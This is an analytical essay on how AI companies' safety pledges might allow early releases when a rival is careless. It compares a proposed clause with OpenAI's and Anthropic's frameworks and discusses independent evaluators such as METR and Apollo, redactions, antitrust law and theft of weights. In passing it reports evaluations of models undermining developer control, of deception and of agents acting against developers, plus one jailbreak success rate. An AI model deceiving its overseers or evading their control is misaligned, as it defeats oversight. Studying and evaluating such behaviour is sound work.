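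An outside decision also takes time. Suppose the rival publishes its model on the day the company's tests begin, and the evaluator needs ten days to reach a finding. After a further seven days' notice, the company could release its model on day 17, 13 days early. If the evaluator needed 23 days, the exception would save no time. That would frustrate an honest company, but the company would only be keeping its original promise.

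The ten-day minimum should be long enough to find the easiest tricks. It also applies when the rival has no safeguards, whereas section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework only requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival. At $200 million a month, the ten days cost the company about $67 million. That could be a waste if novices can already download an equally dangerous model, but the company rarely knows that every attacker would switch to that model.

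Public notice could itself do harm, because announcing that a rival's model helps people make pathogens would show attackers which model to use. Security researchers who find a software flaw face the same problem, and they commonly tell the vendor privately and publish after a fixed period. The company could similarly warn the rival and the government first, then publish a notice that omits the rival's name and any working methods of misusing its model. If the rival then repaired its model, the company would lose its exception, but the public would be safer.

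The duty to finish the tests is hard to meet once customers depend on the model. A company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, or add filters to it, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the clause excludes them.

Companies would probably resist the payment term most. Releasing 13 days early would bring in about $87 million, all of which would go to the fund. But the payment removes only the immediate profit. The company might still want to invoke the exception, because a customer who signs up in those 13 days could stay for years. A company could also refuse to pay, unless it had signed a contract that let the fund sue.

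### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The clause depends on an evaluator that can refuse. After the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* pointed out that no independent body could settle such disputes before a model's release. Outside evaluators have since started working inside both companies.

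Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had received employee-like access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

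Anthropic had broader rights over METR's November review of its Risk Report and could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

Redactions also caused a dispute between Anthropic and a House of Commons committee, which had asked for the full version of METR's report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December 2026 because the material was commercially sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but not to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential.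 He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is also the best answer to a company that won't let an outside evaluator judge its exception because the evidence is secret. The evaluator can see the evidence and publish only the conclusion. The public then has to trust the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters a great deal.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports, however, that METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's acceleration, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. That study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, which is far too long for a decision about a thirty-day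 test.

Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, but the objection about authority still applies to them. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has misjudged something, but it can't stop Anthropic from acting on that judgment.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and for disclosure periods before publication. The assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

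- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
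- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

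In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than that pledge. As OpenAI describes them, all four assessments concern its own models, so none would check whether a rival's safeguards were "comparable" under section 4.3.

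### Can anyone see both companies' safeguards?

METR comes closest among the private evaluators. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, so METR knows things about each company that the other three don't. But the pilot concerned AI agents that might act against their developers, not people who might misuse a model to make weapons. Each company also approved what METR could disclose about it.

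METR could not simply tell OpenAI that Anthropic's safeguards were weak. The companies could agree in advance to let METR answer one yes-or-no question, such as "Does this rival block at least 95 percent of the attempts in our standard test?" But a careless developer has little reason to sign. The invented clause avoids this problem because the evaluator needs access only to the company that wants the exception and to a model that anyone can use.

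An evaluator also has to be able to answer the question. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" AI companies may be premature, because the companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An evaluator can count how often testers get past a filter, but would struggle to certify that two companies' defences against a deceptive model were equally good.

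Government institutes could compare more developers. The UK's AI Security Institute works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models from DeepSeek in 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, one of those models complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Governments may also have intelligence about models that foreign developers haven't released. But governments may want their own country's companies to win, which could make them too willing to believe that a foreign rival is careless.

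Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power over an exception than any evaluator has, because some Risk Reports need its approval. It also approves Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. But the policy gives it no way to learn about a rival's safeguards except through Anthropic, those reviewers or public sources.

| Body | Can it see a rival's safeguards? | Can it refuse an exception? |
|---|---|---|
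| METR | Partly, at companies that give it access | No |
| Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Not through their work at OpenAI | No |
| British and American government institutes | Partly, through voluntary access and tests of public models | No |
| European AI Office | Yes, if the rival sells in Europe, since the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models | Not under a voluntary pledge |
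| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No, except through others | Yes, at Anthropic, when marginal risk plays a major role |
| An industry standards body | Only if its members agree | Only if its members agree |

No existing body can both examine a rival's safeguards properly and refuse an exception. A company could approximate one by dividing the decision between two bodies. An evaluator would determine whether the trigger was met, and only then could a body like the Trust decide whether to use the exception.

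### An industry standards body

Anthropic's policy suggests that standards organisations or auditors could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary mechanisms. OpenAI also wants to develop standards with other companies. A standards organisation could require every member to give the same evaluator access, which would solve much of the problem of getting information about rivals.

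It would also have competitors discuss with each other when they will release products, which competition law often forbids. A safety purpose is not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected the public from unsafe work.

A pledge that a company makes alone carries much less of this risk, because the company isn't agreeing with anyone to hold back a product. An industry body could reduce the risk by setting technical tests, keeping members' plans confidential from one another, and letting each company decide its own release dates. A joint pause would be harder to defend without government approval.

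Members could also take over the body. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a fire-safety association whose members were about to vote on allowing plastic conduit for electrical wiring. Makers of steel conduit and their allies recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. AI developers that pay for a standards body therefore shouldn't control its votes on their own exceptions.

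### Three events under three texts

In the first of three hypothetical cases, a rival publishes the weights of a model that helps novices make a known pathogen and has no working safeguards. In the second, there is only a rumour that such a model is near. In the third, thieves steal the weights of a careful rival's model. In all three, the models are also "highly capable" under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, because its Appendix A is relevant only to models that are.

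| | Invented clause | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, Appendix A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected release | Ten days of tests before release and the rest afterwards | Weaker biological safeguards, if OpenAI's conditions hold | No duty to delay |
| Rumour | No change | No change | The leader's duty to delay may end |
| Theft | No change unless the public can use the model | Unclear | The duty to match careful rivals may end |
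| Who decides | The evaluator on the facts, then the company on whether to use the exception | OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| What the public learns | The finding and the reasons, seven days before release | That OpenAI has adjusted its safeguards, with information to show they are still stronger than the rival's, at no set time | Anthropic's reasoning in its next Risk Report, with redactions |

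After the unprotected release, the invented clause lets the company postpone part of one precaution. But section 4.3 could let OpenAI weaken its filters, monitoring and security, subject to that section's conditions. Anthropic would have to keep its existing biological protections. The public might hear from Anthropic before its next Risk Report, because Anthropic must publish a risk analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

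The rumour has no effect under the invented clause, because the evaluator has no public model to test. It also has no effect under section 4.3, which requires confirmation. If the rumour ended Anthropic's duty to delay as the leader, Appendix A would not require Anthropic to announce the change, so outsiders might learn of it only when Anthropic released its model.

The theft of a rival's weights is the hardest case for section 4.3, which applies when another frontier developer "might develop or release" a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. A company that loses its weights to thieves hasn't released them. OpenAI could argue that the theft proves the rival's security was not comparable, so the rival developed the model without proper safeguards. But then OpenAI would have to stay more protective than the rival, which may have had excellent filters. The clause doesn't cover what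 happens if the thieves run the model without filters.

Appendix A produces a worse result. It requires Anthropic to match its careful rivals only if all of them can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk, including the risk from theft. A company whose weights have just been stolen probably can't. A single theft could therefore release Anthropic from its duty to delay until its safeguards are as good as its rivals', while the same thieves might be planning to rob Anthropic. Anthropic could still choose to pause.

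Under the invented clause, a theft makes no difference while the thieves keep the model to themselves, because most novices still can't use it. If the thieves put the weights online, the evaluator can test them like any other public model, and the company may be able to shorten its tests, but it still can't weaken its own security.

### An exception for emergencies

A genuine emergency may leave no time for an evaluator. In the earlier example, hospitals under cyberattack need a model for finding software flaws that a company has promised not to share. The pledge could let the company act first and face a review afterwards:

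> If a national cybersecurity agency asks for help with an attack that threatens lives, we may give our model to the defenders it names for up to fourteen days. We will charge nothing and record every use. We will announce the decision within three days, and an independent evaluator will publish a review within thirty days after access ends.

The agency decides whether there is an emergency, and the company decides whether to help. An agency might exaggerate the danger, or a government might pressure it to do so. The short time limit and the list of named defenders restrict the damage if that happens, and the review makes it harder to repeat. Announcing the decision within three days could alert the attackers, so the first notice might have to leave out the hospitals' names and how they are using the model.

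OpenAI couldn't use Section 4.3 here because no rival is involved. It might not need an exception, since its framework already counts limiting a model to trustworthy users as a safeguard against misuse. OpenAI's leaders would decide whether that was enough, and the public might learn about it only if OpenAI treated the access as a major deployment. Appendix A has no emergency scenario either. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks, so it wouldn't prevent Anthropic from helping the hospitals unless the model was also highly capable and Anthropic had a duty to delay.

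The rule against charging for the model helps deter companies from invoking the exception needlessly, and it separates good motives from bad ones better than a fixed fee for invoking it would. A company that only wanted to launch early would gain little from lending the model free of charge to a few named hospitals for two weeks.
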